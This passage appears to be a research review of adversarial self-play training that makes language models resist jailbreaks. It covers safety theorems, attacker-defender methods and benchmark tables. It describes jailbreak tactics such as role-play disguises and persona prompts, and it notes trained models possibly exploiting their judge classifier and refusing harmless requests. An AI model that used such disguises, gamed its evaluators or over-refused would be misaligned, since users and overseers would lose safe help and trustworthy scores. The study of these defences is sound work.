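Suppose also that the attacker disguises its requests so well that the defender can't tell harmful ones from harmless ones. If the defender answers with probability *q*, its expected loss is *q* on a harmful request and 1 − *q* on a harmless one. The attacker will send whichever kind gives the larger expected loss, so the defender minimizes its worst-case loss by choosing *q* = 1/2, which makes both losses 1/2. If the attacker sends each kind half the time, the defender's expected loss is 1/2 whatever it does. These two policies are therefore an equilibrium, in which the defender is wrong half the time.

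The defender can improve on this result by recognizing requests more accurately, but not by playing more. If it classifies each kind of request correctly with probability *a*, and *a* is above 1/2, it can follow its own classification and lose only 1 − *a*. For example, a defender that is right 90% of the time loses 0.1.

The players may also never reach the equilibrium. Suppose each one switches to the best response to the other's last policy. If the defender answers everything, the attacker sends harmful requests. The defender then refuses everything, so the attacker switches to harmless requests. The defender goes back to answering everything, and the cycle repeats.

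### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues assume that an unsafe reply earns the defender −1, that a safe reply earns between 0 and 1, and that the defender can always refuse, which counts as safe and earns 0. Their theorem is that at any Nash equilibrium the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
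2. An attacker that sent this prompt every time would hold the defender's average reward to −1.
3. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well as that, so the defender's average reward at the equilibrium is also −1.
4. But the defender could switch to refusing everything, which would earn it 0.
5. It could therefore gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies were not an equilibrium after all.

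"Safe" here means the reward model gives the reply a score of at least zero. If the reward model mistakes a harmful reply for a harmless one, that reply counts as safe under the theorem. The theorem also assumes an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state that it does not guarantee that training will reach one.

The proof has another gap. It assumes the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. For a random defender, the same reasoning shows only that its *average* reward on each prompt is at least zero. If the best safe reply to a prompt is a refusal worth 0, any chance of an unsafe reply makes the average negative, so the guarantee holds in full. But if the prompt also has a helpful safe answer worth 1, the defender could give that answer half the time and an unsafe one the other half, and still average zero.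 The guarantee is therefore weakest for requests that have both a legitimate answer and a dangerous one, such as many questions about computer security.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam a single model plays both sides, with different instructions for each. The requests come from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. A training step works as follows:

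1. The program draws requests from a pool of 26,000, half of them harmful. It passes half of each kind to the defender unchanged and gives the rest to the attacker.
2. The model, acting as attacker, reasons in private and rewrites its request. It might turn a request for an insult about a named colleague into a less obvious request for the same insult, or make a request for a compliment look suspicious.
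3. The same model, acting as defender, sees only the rewritten request. It reasons in private and replies.
4. A classifier called WildGuard decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.
5. The training algorithm, a simplified relative of PPO, works out how much better or worse than usual each role did, and updates the shared parameters.

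The reasoning is private because a defender that could read the attacker's plan would not have to see through the disguise. The rewards include *h* for harmfulness and *f* for refusing the right requests.

| Request | Defender's reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | *h* + *f* |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | *h* − *f* |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −*h* − *f* |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | *h* + *f* |
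| Harmless | Refusal | *h* − *f* |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −*h* + *f* |

The attacker gets the negative of each figure, so it gains when the defender refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one. Outside the zero-sum game, both roles also get a reward for following the required format, and the attacker gets another if rewriting a request doesn't change whether it is harmful.

These rewards are closer to the second version of the small game than to the game in the theorem, where refusing carries no penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies if the extra rewards act as constraints on the players' policies, such as a constraint that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. But that constraint rules out a defender that refuses everything, which step 4 of the proof relies on. The proof would still work if some permitted defender were safe on every prompt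 without refusing any harmless one. There may be no such defender if the attacker can make harmful and harmless requests indistinguishable. Penalising over-refusal makes the trained model more useful, but it also makes the guarantee depend on how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

Liu and colleagues use a single model for both roles because training two would roughly double the memory needed, and because a model that attacks itself should find its own weaknesses instead of another model's. Training for 200 steps took two to four hours on four H200 GPUs. In the full method, they also trained the model on 30,000 ordinary conversations, with answers written by the original model, to preserve its ability to chat.

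### Results on five models

The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3.1 8B, and a copy of that Llama model with its tendency to refuse removed. For comparison, they also trained each model only as a defender. The table gives percentages for the original model, the defender-only model and the self-play model, in that order. Training for both the defender-only and self-play versions included the extra conversations. The attacks are all static, and those from HarmBench came from 15 methods that other researchers had run against other models. The DAN attacks are prompts for the model to adopt a persona without restrictions.

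| Model | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, HarmBench attacks | ASR, DAN | Disguised harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 / 65.5 / 53.9 | 26.5 / 19.3 / 17.8 | 51.7 / 32.8 / 33.0 | 99.2 / 98.5 / 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 / 56.6 / 48.9 | 27.8 / 15.9 / 16.1 | 39.0 / 21.4 / 22.2 | 99.2 / 99.2 / 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 / 50.5 / 37.2 | 13.1 / 8.4 / 6.4 | 21.7 / 10.4 / 10.6 | 99.2 / 98.8 / 96.9 |
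| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 25.9 / 21.4 | 25.9 / 13.7 / 14.4 | 54.0 / 23.0 / 23.9 | 98.4 / 94.1 / 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1 / 43.2 / 24.0 | 65.4 / 26.0 / 22.1 | 93.7 / 45.2 / 39.6 | 99.2 / 89.4 / 80.6 |

Self-play made every model much more resistant. It caused little over-refusal except in the Llama model that had started without refusals, and the four ordinary models answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless requests after training. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports safety improvements of up to 95%. That figure matches the result for harmful requests without a jailbreak, where Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The improvements against jailbreaks were smaller.

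The comparison with defender-only training gives weaker support for training against an attacker that also learns. Self-play did clearly better on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests. On HarmBench and DAN, the four ordinary models did about equally well with either kind of training. The self-play models also answered fewer disguised harmless requests in all five cases.

Without the extra conversations, self-play had a broader advantage. On Qwen2.5 14B, it reduced the success rate of DAN attacks to 4.0%, compared with 12.2% for defender-only training, and of HarmBench attacks to 4.6%, compared with 8.3%. But the model became much worse at chatting. Judges preferred its answers to GPT-4o's only 21.0% of the time, down from 36.9% for the original model. Adding the extra conversations restored chat quality but reduced some of the added resistance.

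The comparison with defender-only models is also a weak test of the central claim. Liu and colleagues describe these models as trained against static attacks, but the data they list appear to be plain requests that no attacker had rewritten. Self-play may have done better only because its defender saw some disguised requests in training. A fairer comparison would use a frozen attacker to rewrite the same requests. The instruction-ranking experiment by Wallace and colleagues is better evidence for training against an opponent that changes, because it did include fixed attackers.

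Liu and colleagues then attacked the three Qwen models with methods that adapt to the defender's replies. PAIR's success rate fell by 39% to 51% of its original value, depending on the model. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell less. It went from 88% to 62% on the 3B model, from 88% to 80% on the 7B model and from 76% to 66% on the 14B model. X-Teaming was tested on only 50 goals, so the drop on the 7B model represents four goals.

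WildGuard supplied the training rewards and also scored several of the benchmarks, so the defenders might have learned its mistakes. This is unlikely to fully explain the results, because the adaptive tests used other judges. Liu and colleagues also trained the 7B model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and it outperformed the WildGuard-trained model on 8 of 11 measures.

In their tests, self-play balanced safety and usefulness much better than Sheshadri and colleagues' latent adversarial training. When they applied latent adversarial training to Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks to 2.3%, compared with 13.8% for self-play. But the resulting model answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 94.8% for self-play. That training run may have been unusually bad, because the same model answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests,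 and other teams measured much less over-refusal after similar training.

### Variety in the attacks

There is stronger evidence that training the defender alongside the attacker keeps attacks varied. Liu and colleagues compared their self-play attacker with one trained against a fixed defender. They took about 250 attacks from each and had GPT-4o assign each attack to one of 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender surrounded the request with a detailed story in 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 29.8% of its attacks.

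They summarised the spread of tactics as 2^*H*, where *H* is the entropy of the tactics in bits. This is the number of equally common tactics that would have the same entropy. It was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the other attacker. The ICML abstract reports a 17.8% gain in variety on a measure that compares the meanings of whole attacks.

Much of this gain comes from avoiding mode collapse. The self-play attacker's output was only about 4% more varied in meaning than that of the untrained model it started from. The untrained model also assigned lower probability to the trained attacker's prompts than to its own. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of new strategies, although odd or garbled text would also get low probability.

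It is less clear that variety makes the defender robust. Without private reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks. Yet on Qwen2.5 14B the resulting defender had an ASR of 30.8% on WildJailbreak, close to the 27.2% with private reasoning and far below the 51.4% for defender-only training (all without the extra conversations). On Llama 3.1 8B, private reasoning mainly reduced over-refusal. The model answered 52.8% of disguised harmless requests without it, 85.2% with it, and 93.6% when the extra conversations were also added.

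### The objection to shared weights

When one set of parameters plays both roles, any training of the attacker also changes the defender. Liu and colleagues saw one effect of this when Llama 3.1 8B, acting as attacker, refused to write the attack 25.3% of the time. No Qwen model refused more than 0.11% of the time. They attribute the difference to Llama's general tendency to refuse, and note that its defender still improved. But a defender has less to learn from when a quarter of the attacker's outputs are refusals.

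La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, developed this into a general objection. If both roles share the parameters *θ*, each training step moves them in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_A,y_D)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big].$$

The first gradient changes the probability of the defender's reply, and the second changes the probability of the attacker's prompt. When the defender resists, *r* is positive, so the step makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, *r* is negative, so the step makes the harmful reply less likely and the attack more likely.

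These would be normal moves for two opponents with separate parameters, but they can interfere when the attacker and defender share parameters. A model that learns to refuse an insult in a scene from a play may also become less able to write such a scene as the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues argue that training then reaches a compromise between the two roles, which they call self-consistency, where the model mostly writes attacks it can already handle. The defender wins nearly every game, but only because the attacks no longer challenge it.

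The formula shows only that this can happen, because the effect of a defender's step on the attacker depends on the angle between the two roles' gradients, and that angle could differ from model to model. The derivation also leaves out the separate instructions for each role, which let one network behave quite differently as attacker and as defender. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether self-consistency is a serious problem.

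They also found a fault in the guarantee unrelated to shared weights. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no reply can earn more than 0, and the defender refuses everything. The defender can't gain by answering, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender's reward below 0, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same attacker is also in equilibrium with an ideal defender, which refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one as well as possible. The average reward is 0 in both cases, because the attacker never sends the harmless requests that would reveal the difference. Reaching an equilibrium is therefore no evidence that the defender is useful.

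This objection shows decisively that the theorem does not guarantee a usable model. It applies less to Self-RedTeam's actual training, which includes harmless requests and penalizes the defender for refusing them. The four ordinary models still answered over 93% of the disguised harmless requests.

### Separate adapters on a frozen model

Other researchers separate the roles by training two complete models. To train fewer parameters, La Malfa and colleagues froze the original model and gave the attacker and the defender each an adapter, 0.9% to 3.3% of the model's size. Each role's training changes only its own adapter, so the attacker affects the defender only through the prompts it writes. The team kept Self-RedTeam's prompts and judge, and called their version Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS).

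The table gives percentages for the original model, Self-RedTeam and ABS, in that order. The last column is the average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, HarmBench attacks | ASR, DAN | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 94.9 / 88.5 / 72.1 | 24.1 / 15.6 / 8.8 | 67.7 / 60.3 / 32.0 | 96.0 / 93.2 / 95.2 | 74.5 / 67.1 / 73.8 |
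| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7 / 72.6 / 75.6 | 23.4 / 15.6 / 15.6 | 61.3 / 42.3 / 38.3 | 91.2 / 88.8 / 88.4 | 85.0 / 81.8 / 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 84.5 / 66.1 / 70.6 | 11.9 / 5.6 / 9.3 | 64.7 / 46.7 / 44.6 | 98.4 / 96.8 / 96.8 | 87.4 / 87.8 / 87.4 |

ABS was clearly better on the smallest model, about equal on the 7B model and somewhat worse on the largest, where Self-RedTeam did better on five of seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. If sharing weights seriously weakened the attacker, giving the two roles separate weights should have helped at every size. A larger model may have enough capacity to keep the roles apart even when they share weights. If so, the objection applies only to small models.

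Even the result for the smallest model is uncertain. La Malfa and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam reduced the ASR on WildJailbreak from 94.9% to 88.5%, but Liu and colleagues had measured a fall from 86.6% to 53.9% for the same method and model. Either La Malfa and colleagues tested a weaker copy of Self-RedTeam or the two teams used different test settings, and either difference could also explain ABS's advantage.

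The best evidence for the objection comes from testing the attackers directly. La Malfa and colleagues had each trained attacker rewrite 100 harmful requests, sent the results to the original, untrained model, and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. The 3B attackers succeeded 35% of the time with ABS and 18% with Self-RedTeam, and the 7B attackers 24% and 9%. The attackers with their own adapters were about two to three times as effective against the same defender.

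They also set each method's attacker against the other's defender. ABS attackers succeeded against Self-RedTeam defenders 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded against ABS defenders 6% of the time at both sizes. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-weight defender is much more permissive. But the two pairings differ in attacker as well as defender, and the ABS attackers had already proved stronger. Compared with the untrained model, Self-RedTeam's 7B defender reduced the success rate of the attacks it faced by a quarter and ABS's by a third, which is not a large difference.

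It is also unclear whether shared weights made the Self-RedTeam attackers weak. According to GPT-5.4's analysis, the 3B attacker often failed at the basic task, writing advice on improving a prompt instead of an attack. ABS also differs from Self-RedTeam in freezing the original model, training far fewer parameters, and using different learning rates and a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training one shared adapter with the same settings would have shown how much of the gain came from separating the weights.

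Some training runs with adapters collapsed, which was a new problem. One 7B model worked normally after 50 steps, but after 100 it answered only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless requests. Collapsed models typically produced long rows of exclamation marks.

### How close training comes to the guarantee

A weaker version of the theorem holds near an equilibrium, which makes the result more useful in practice. Suppose that neither player could gain more than *ε* by changing its policy. The defender can earn 0 by refusing everything, so its average reward must be at least −*ε*. The attacker can lower that by at most another *ε* by switching to a single prompt, so the defender's average reward on any prompt is at least −2*ε*. On a prompt where the best safe reply is a refusal, the chance of an unsafe reply is therefore at most 2*ε*. If *ε* = 0.01, the limit is 2% per attempt, but an attacker who sent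 the worst such prompt 100 times could still succeed at least once with a probability of up to 87%.

By this standard the trained models were far from equilibrium. In the theorem's game, *ε* is at least 0.5 if any prompt reliably gets an unsafe reply. After self-play, between 21% and 54% of WildJailbreak's attacks still worked on the five models, according to the same classifier that had supplied the training rewards. In training, the defender's success rate against its own attacker levelled off near 100%. Liu and colleagues point to this as a sign that the defender was approaching the safe region, but equilibrium requires it to withstand every attacker. Either self-consistency or 200 steps of training against an attacker with a limited range would produce this contrast.

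Developers can use the theorem to detect unfinished training. If a new attacker can reliably get replies that the training judge counts as unsafe, the game has not reached an equilibrium, no matter how often the defender was winning when training stopped.

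## Self-play with separate models and other rewards

Self-RedTeam shares one set of weights between attacker and defender, gives them opposite rewards, uses a fixed judge, and writes new attacks at every step without storing old ones. Four later systems change different combinations of these choices. AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), trains separate models whose rewards are not exact opposites. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also separates the models but keeps nearly opposite rewards. Safety Self-Play, from *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the shared weights and adds a memory of past failures. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge, as a third model.

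| System | Weights | Objectives | Judge | Old attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | Separate | Different | Fixed; compares two answers | Not stored, but a running average of each model's weights writes the training text |
| MAGIC | Separate | Opposite, apart from a formatting reward | Fixed; labels each answer | Not stored, but each model stays frozen for 15 steps while the other trains |
| Safety Self-Play | Shared | Opposite | Fixed; scores each answer from 1 to 5 | Stored failures come back for more practice |
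| TriPlay-RL | Separate (three models) | Different | Trained; sorts answers into three classes | Stored successes, which the attacker loses reward for resembling |

### Why AdvGame is not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, even if the failure has nothing to do with safety. Paulus and colleagues argue that the easiest way to make the defender fail is to confuse it into writing gibberish, which is a bad response to harmful and harmless requests alike. The defender would then learn to stay coherent but learn little about resisting jailbreaks.

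AdvGame therefore rewards the players for two different qualities, compliance and deflection. An answer complies if it fulfills the original request. It deflects if it offers safe, related information instead. The judge is instructed to score a flat refusal 3 to 5 out of 10 and a good deflection 8 to 10.

| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | Compliance |
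| Harmless | Compliance | Deflection |

Gibberish no longer earns either player a reward. The attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. For example, it might get the defender to write an insult about a named colleague by presenting it as a line in a play, or make a request for a compliment look so suspicious that the defender refuses.

The judge sees the original request and the answer but not the attacker's rewrite, so the attacker can't mislead the judge with inserted text. But the judge also can't see when a rewrite changes the request's intent. If the attacker turned the request for a compliment into a request for a recipe, the defender would supply a recipe, and the judge would mistake it for a deflection. A separate check therefore tests whether each rewrite keeps the original intent, and a rewrite that fails always loses to one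 that passes.

The argument about gibberish is plausible, but Paulus and colleagues report no run of AdvGame with opposite rewards, so they haven't shown how often the problem arises. The argument also applies mainly to judges that rate the quality of answers, as AdvGame's do. Self-RedTeam's classifier labels only whether an answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Nonsense is presumably neither, so it would earn the defender full reward on a harmless request.

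### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Paulus and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models were unreliable at giving answers absolute scores but better at saying which of two answers was preferable. AdvGame uses only the preference. It assumes that each answer *y* has a hidden reward *R*(*y*), and that the judge prefers *y* to *y*′ with probability

$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(R(y)-R(y')\big),$$

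where *σ* turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the better answer.

Training never has to estimate *R*. Rearranging the exact solution given earlier for a reward with a KL penalty shows that *R*(*y*) equals *β* times the log of how much more likely the trained model makes *y* than the reference model does, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when two rewards are subtracted. This gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

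$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*_w the preferred answer and *y*_l the other answer. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to where it started. The attacker uses the same loss, with rewritten requests in place of answers. A second version of AdvGame uses a squared loss like CAPO's, which stops rewarding a wider gap between the two once the gap reaches a target.

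Each training step goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of each request, and the program checks that they keep the original intent.
2. The defender writes two answers to each version that passes.
3. The judge picks the answer that better serves the defender's goal. The two answers become a training pair for the defender.
4. The judge takes the winning answer to each version and picks the one that better serves the attacker's goal. The two versions become a training pair for the attacker.
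5. Both models update. The program then updates a running average of each model's weights, and these averaged models write the text for the next step.

Step 4 uses the defender's better answers so that the attacker prepares for a slightly stronger defender than the present one.

Paulus and colleagues also prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium. However, their proof assumes that the defender knows the original request and whether it was harmful, while the real defender sees only the rewritten version. The proof therefore leaves out the problem of telling disguised harmful requests from harmless ones, which limits any real defender.

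### What AdvGame achieved

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, the attacker started from a copy with its refusals removed, because the ordinary model refused to write attacks. The table gives percentages for, in order, the original model, Self-RedTeam, AdvGame with preferences (trained with DPO) and AdvGame with absolute scores (trained with GRPO). The first three tests use static attacks, and the next three were run afresh against each finished model. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several revisions of a prompt at once. ArenaHard measures chat quality.

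| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, WildJailbreak | 69.6 / 41.1 / 8.5 / 22.3 | 58.6 / 11.5 / 6.4 / 1.5 |
| ASR, HarmBench attacks | 31.6 / 16.8 / 4.7 / 14.9 | 25.0 / 14.9 / 7.4 / 1.7 |
| ASR, DAN | 36.3 / 36.3 / 10.3 / 31.7 | 49.3 / 32.3 / 42.0 / 0.3 |
| ASR, PAIR | 45.0 / 37.2 / 7.2 / 15.0 | 42.5 / 23.7 / 9.1 / 7.6 |
| ASR, TAP | 48.8 / 40.3 / 10.0 / 18.1 | 49.0 / 34.5 / 12.8 / 8.4 |
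| ASR, GCG | 61.6 / 23.4 / 25.3 / 32.9 | 42.8 / 25.3 / 24.4 / 9.4 |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 100.0 / 98.4 / 94.4 / 93.6 | 98.8 / 72.8 / 69.9 / 45.6 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 82.4 / 82.8 / 81.2 / 85.2 | 84.4 / 75.6 / 88.0 / 80.8 |
| ArenaHard | 55.5 / 52.2 / 61.3 / 51.5 | 33.6 / 13.6 / 41.0 / 20.7 |

The Qwen results are impressive. The success of PAIR and TAP fell by about four fifths, even though both attacks adapt to the defender and neither was used to train it, and the model still answered 94.4% of disguised harmless requests. Chat quality rose, but the score on BBH, a reasoning test, fell from 68.1 to 64.5. AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which uses unreadable suffixes. Paulus and colleagues did not aim to stop such suffixes and would leave them to a filter that detects unnatural text.

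Llama resisted jailbreaks partly by becoming more cautious. The preference version answered only 69.9% of disguised harmless requests, down from 98.8%. The scored version, which has the lowest ASRs in nearly every row, answered fewer than half of them.

The comparison with Self-RedTeam is fairer on Qwen, where the team tested the model that Liu and colleagues had released. For Llama, the team trained its own Self-RedTeam model from the public code. This was probably a poor copy, since it answered 72.8% of disguised harmless requests, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured 93.6%. AdvGame also had far more computation available, up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. If its runs lasted the full 48 hours on all 16, they took roughly 50 to 100 times as many GPU hours as Liu and colleagues reported for Self-RedTeam.

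#### Which changes helped

The scored version of AdvGame is the most similar to Self-RedTeam, and differs mainly in using separate weights and different objectives. On Qwen, it did much better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak and PAIR but only slightly better on the HarmBench attacks. Switching from scores to preferences brought another large gain but also changed the training algorithm.

Paulus and colleagues then changed one component at a time on Qwen. When the preference version got its pairs from a judge that scored answers separately instead of comparing them, both safety and usefulness fell in the final tests, although rewards during training were higher. They suspect that the models had learned to exploit the judge. Giving the GRPO version a judge that compared two answers made it safer but less useful.

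Letting the attacker learn also made the defender safer, with no loss of usefulness. But the fixed attacker in this test had learned only to produce the right format, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a changing attacker from the benefit of a competent one. The team reports no test that changed only whether the attacker and defender share weights.

#### The attacker on its own

The trained attacker was tested only on the original Qwen and Llama models and on defenders trained from them, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it is a general tool for testing arbitrary models remains untested. With ten attempts per goal and no search, it succeeded on 55.6% of HarmBench goals against the original Qwen model, behind GCG but ahead of PAIR and TAP. Against the original Llama model it succeeded on 34.4%, the lowest rate of the four attacks. These are good results for an attacker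 that never sees the target's replies.

### A defender that moves second

Under Liu and colleagues' theorem, a defender that samples its replies at random can still occasionally give an unsafe one. Wen and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by treating the game as sequential, with the defender replying after it sees the attacker's prompt. They require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's policy is the best possible for every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

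The proof first shows that, on any given prompt, the best policy uses only replies with the highest available reward, because giving any probability to a worse reply would lower the average. The defender can always refuse, and a refusal earns at least zero, so the highest available reward is at least zero. Every reply the defender might give therefore earns at least zero, which means it is safe.

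MAGIC's rewards meet this condition. The defender gains 1 for a safe reply and loses 1 for an unsafe one. It also gains or loses 0.5 depending on whether it refuses the right requests. Refusing a harmless request therefore still earns 0.5, while an unsafe reply never earns more than −0.5. The stronger equilibrium also rules out the useless defender that La Malfa and colleagues constructed, because refusing every harmless request is no longer optimal, even if the attacker never sends one.

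But the proof doesn't use the attacker. It assumes that the defender responds to every prompt as well as possible, and concludes that such a defender is safe. Training a real model to respond that well is the difficult part, and MAGIC's defender trains only on the prompts its attacker writes.

The attacker first learns to imitate examples that cover 20 kinds of rewriting, such as role-play, persuasion and translation, and include reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then the defender and the attacker take turns training with GRPO, for 15 steps each. The table gives percentages for the original model, Self-RedTeam and MAGIC. Wen and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo against the finished models, but had no Self-RedTeam version of Llama to attack.

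| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, WildJailbreak | 70.1 / 44.2 / 19.8 | 58.3 / 40.2 / 7.6 | 65.9 / 21.4 / 14.7 |
| ASR, HarmBench attacks | 36.3 / 23.7 / 5.5 | 17.1 / 8.3 / 1.3 | 21.3 / 14.4 / 1.7 |
| ASR, DAN | 32.7 / 32.3 / 4.3 | 17.3 / 13.6 / 0.3 | 51.7 / 23.9 / 5.0 |
| ASR, PAIR | 44.4 / 31.9 / 25.3 | 31.9 / 25.3 / 21.9 | 37.2 / – / 20.9 |
| ASR, TAP | 63.8 / 40.0 / 35.6 | 49.7 / 40.0 / 30.6 | 45.9 / – / 24.7 |
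| ASR, AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 / 66.9 / 54.7 | 79.1 / 56.6 / 30.3 | 59.7 / – / 26.6 |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 99.2 / 98.0 / 96.8 | 100.0 / 99.2 / 94.4 | 99.2 / 93.6 / 96.8 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 94.0 / 90.4 / 94.5 | 93.6 / 92.4 / 88.8 | 90.8 / 94.9 / 93.2 |

After MAGIC training, the static HarmBench attacks almost never succeeded and the models refused few harmless requests, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on more than half the goals against the 7B model. X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, reached 85.4% of its goals within ten strategies against the MAGIC-trained model, compared with 94.9% against the original model and 89.9% against Self-RedTeam.

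The choice of judge explains part of the contrast between static and adaptive attacks. Qwen3Guard supplied MAGIC's training rewards and also scored the static tests on the Qwen models, while GPT-4o scored the adaptive ones. On plain HarmBench requests, the original 7B model's ASR was nearly the same under Qwen3Guard (25.0%) and GPT-4o (25.6%), but the MAGIC defender's was 1.9% under Qwen3Guard and 13.4% under GPT-4o. The defender may have learned to give answers that Qwen3Guard in particular scores as safe, but Self-RedTeam, which trained with a different classifier, shows a similar gap (4.7% and 19.4%), so the two judges may just differ in how they score the kind of answer that safety training produces.

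The Llama comparison is also unsettled. Wen and colleagues copied Self-RedTeam's 21.4% on WildJailbreak from the original paper. On the same test, MAGIC gets 14.7% in their main table but 28.1% in an appendix table, which would make it worse than Self-RedTeam.

The evidence that the trained attacker works on other models is stronger for MAGIC than for AdvGame. With one rewrite per request, MAGIC's attacker reached an ASR of 64.2% on a Mistral 7B model, compared with 46.8% for an untrained attacker, and 31.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24.7%. The test didn't include an attacker trained only by imitation, so it's unclear how much the game contributed. Wen and colleagues also report that the attacker found new strategies. Their main example combines role-play with translation, which appear separately in the imitation data.

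### The argument about conflicting gradients

Wen and colleagues use separate models for the attacker and defender, arguing that sharing weights inevitably produces conflicting gradients. This is a stronger form of La Malfa and colleagues' objection. Paulus and colleagues argue similarly and add that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted will be an unsafe defender.

Researchers could test this directly by measuring the angle between the two roles' gradients, or by training MAGIC with a single shared model. Wen and colleagues report neither test. Their evidence is that MAGIC beats Self-RedTeam, but MAGIC also has a different judge, an attacker with prior training, and a defender that doesn't reason privately. The judge alone could matter a good deal, since Self-RedTeam did better on most measures with Qwen3Guard. La Malfa and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of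 shared weights, and found no clear benefit from using separate weights in larger models.

A practical advantage of separate models is that a developer can start the attacker from a model that doesn't refuse requests, or train it to attack before self-play begins, without changing the defender's weights.

### What a learning attacker adds

MAGIC's ablations include the control that Self-RedTeam lacked, in which a competent attacker rewrites the same requests but stays frozen. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B, with AlpacaEval measuring chat quality.

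| Attacker during training | ASR, WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen, after imitation phase | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Learning, no imitation phase | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Learning, after imitation phase (full MAGIC) | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

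(Another table in the paper gives the first ASR as 12.7%.)

The full method has the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the four, but its defender refuses fewer harmless requests and chats better. Without an attacker, the defender is never trained on harmless requests that look suspicious, and it learns to refuse about half of them.

The learning attacker probably did not make the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, the average of the harmful-answer and wrongful-refusal rates was 10.6% with the frozen attacker and 11.5% with full MAGIC. For Llama, the averages were 17.4% and 16.3%. Most of the difference on this test therefore comes from the defender answering more requests, which a developer might also achieve by penalising refusals more heavily. All the ablation tests used static prompts, so a learning attacker may still help against adaptive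 attacks.

### Practising on past failures

A defender in continuous self-play always faces the newest attacks, so it may forget how to resist old ones or never learn to resist some of them. Wang and colleagues address this in Safety Self-Play, which trains one model as both attacker and defender. A judge scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). The defender's reward is (5 − score)/4, and the attacker's is 1 minus the defender's reward.

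The program keeps two pools, one of goals on which the attacker did badly and one of attacks on which the defender did badly. It chooses what to replay by giving each item *i* a priority of

$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}},$$

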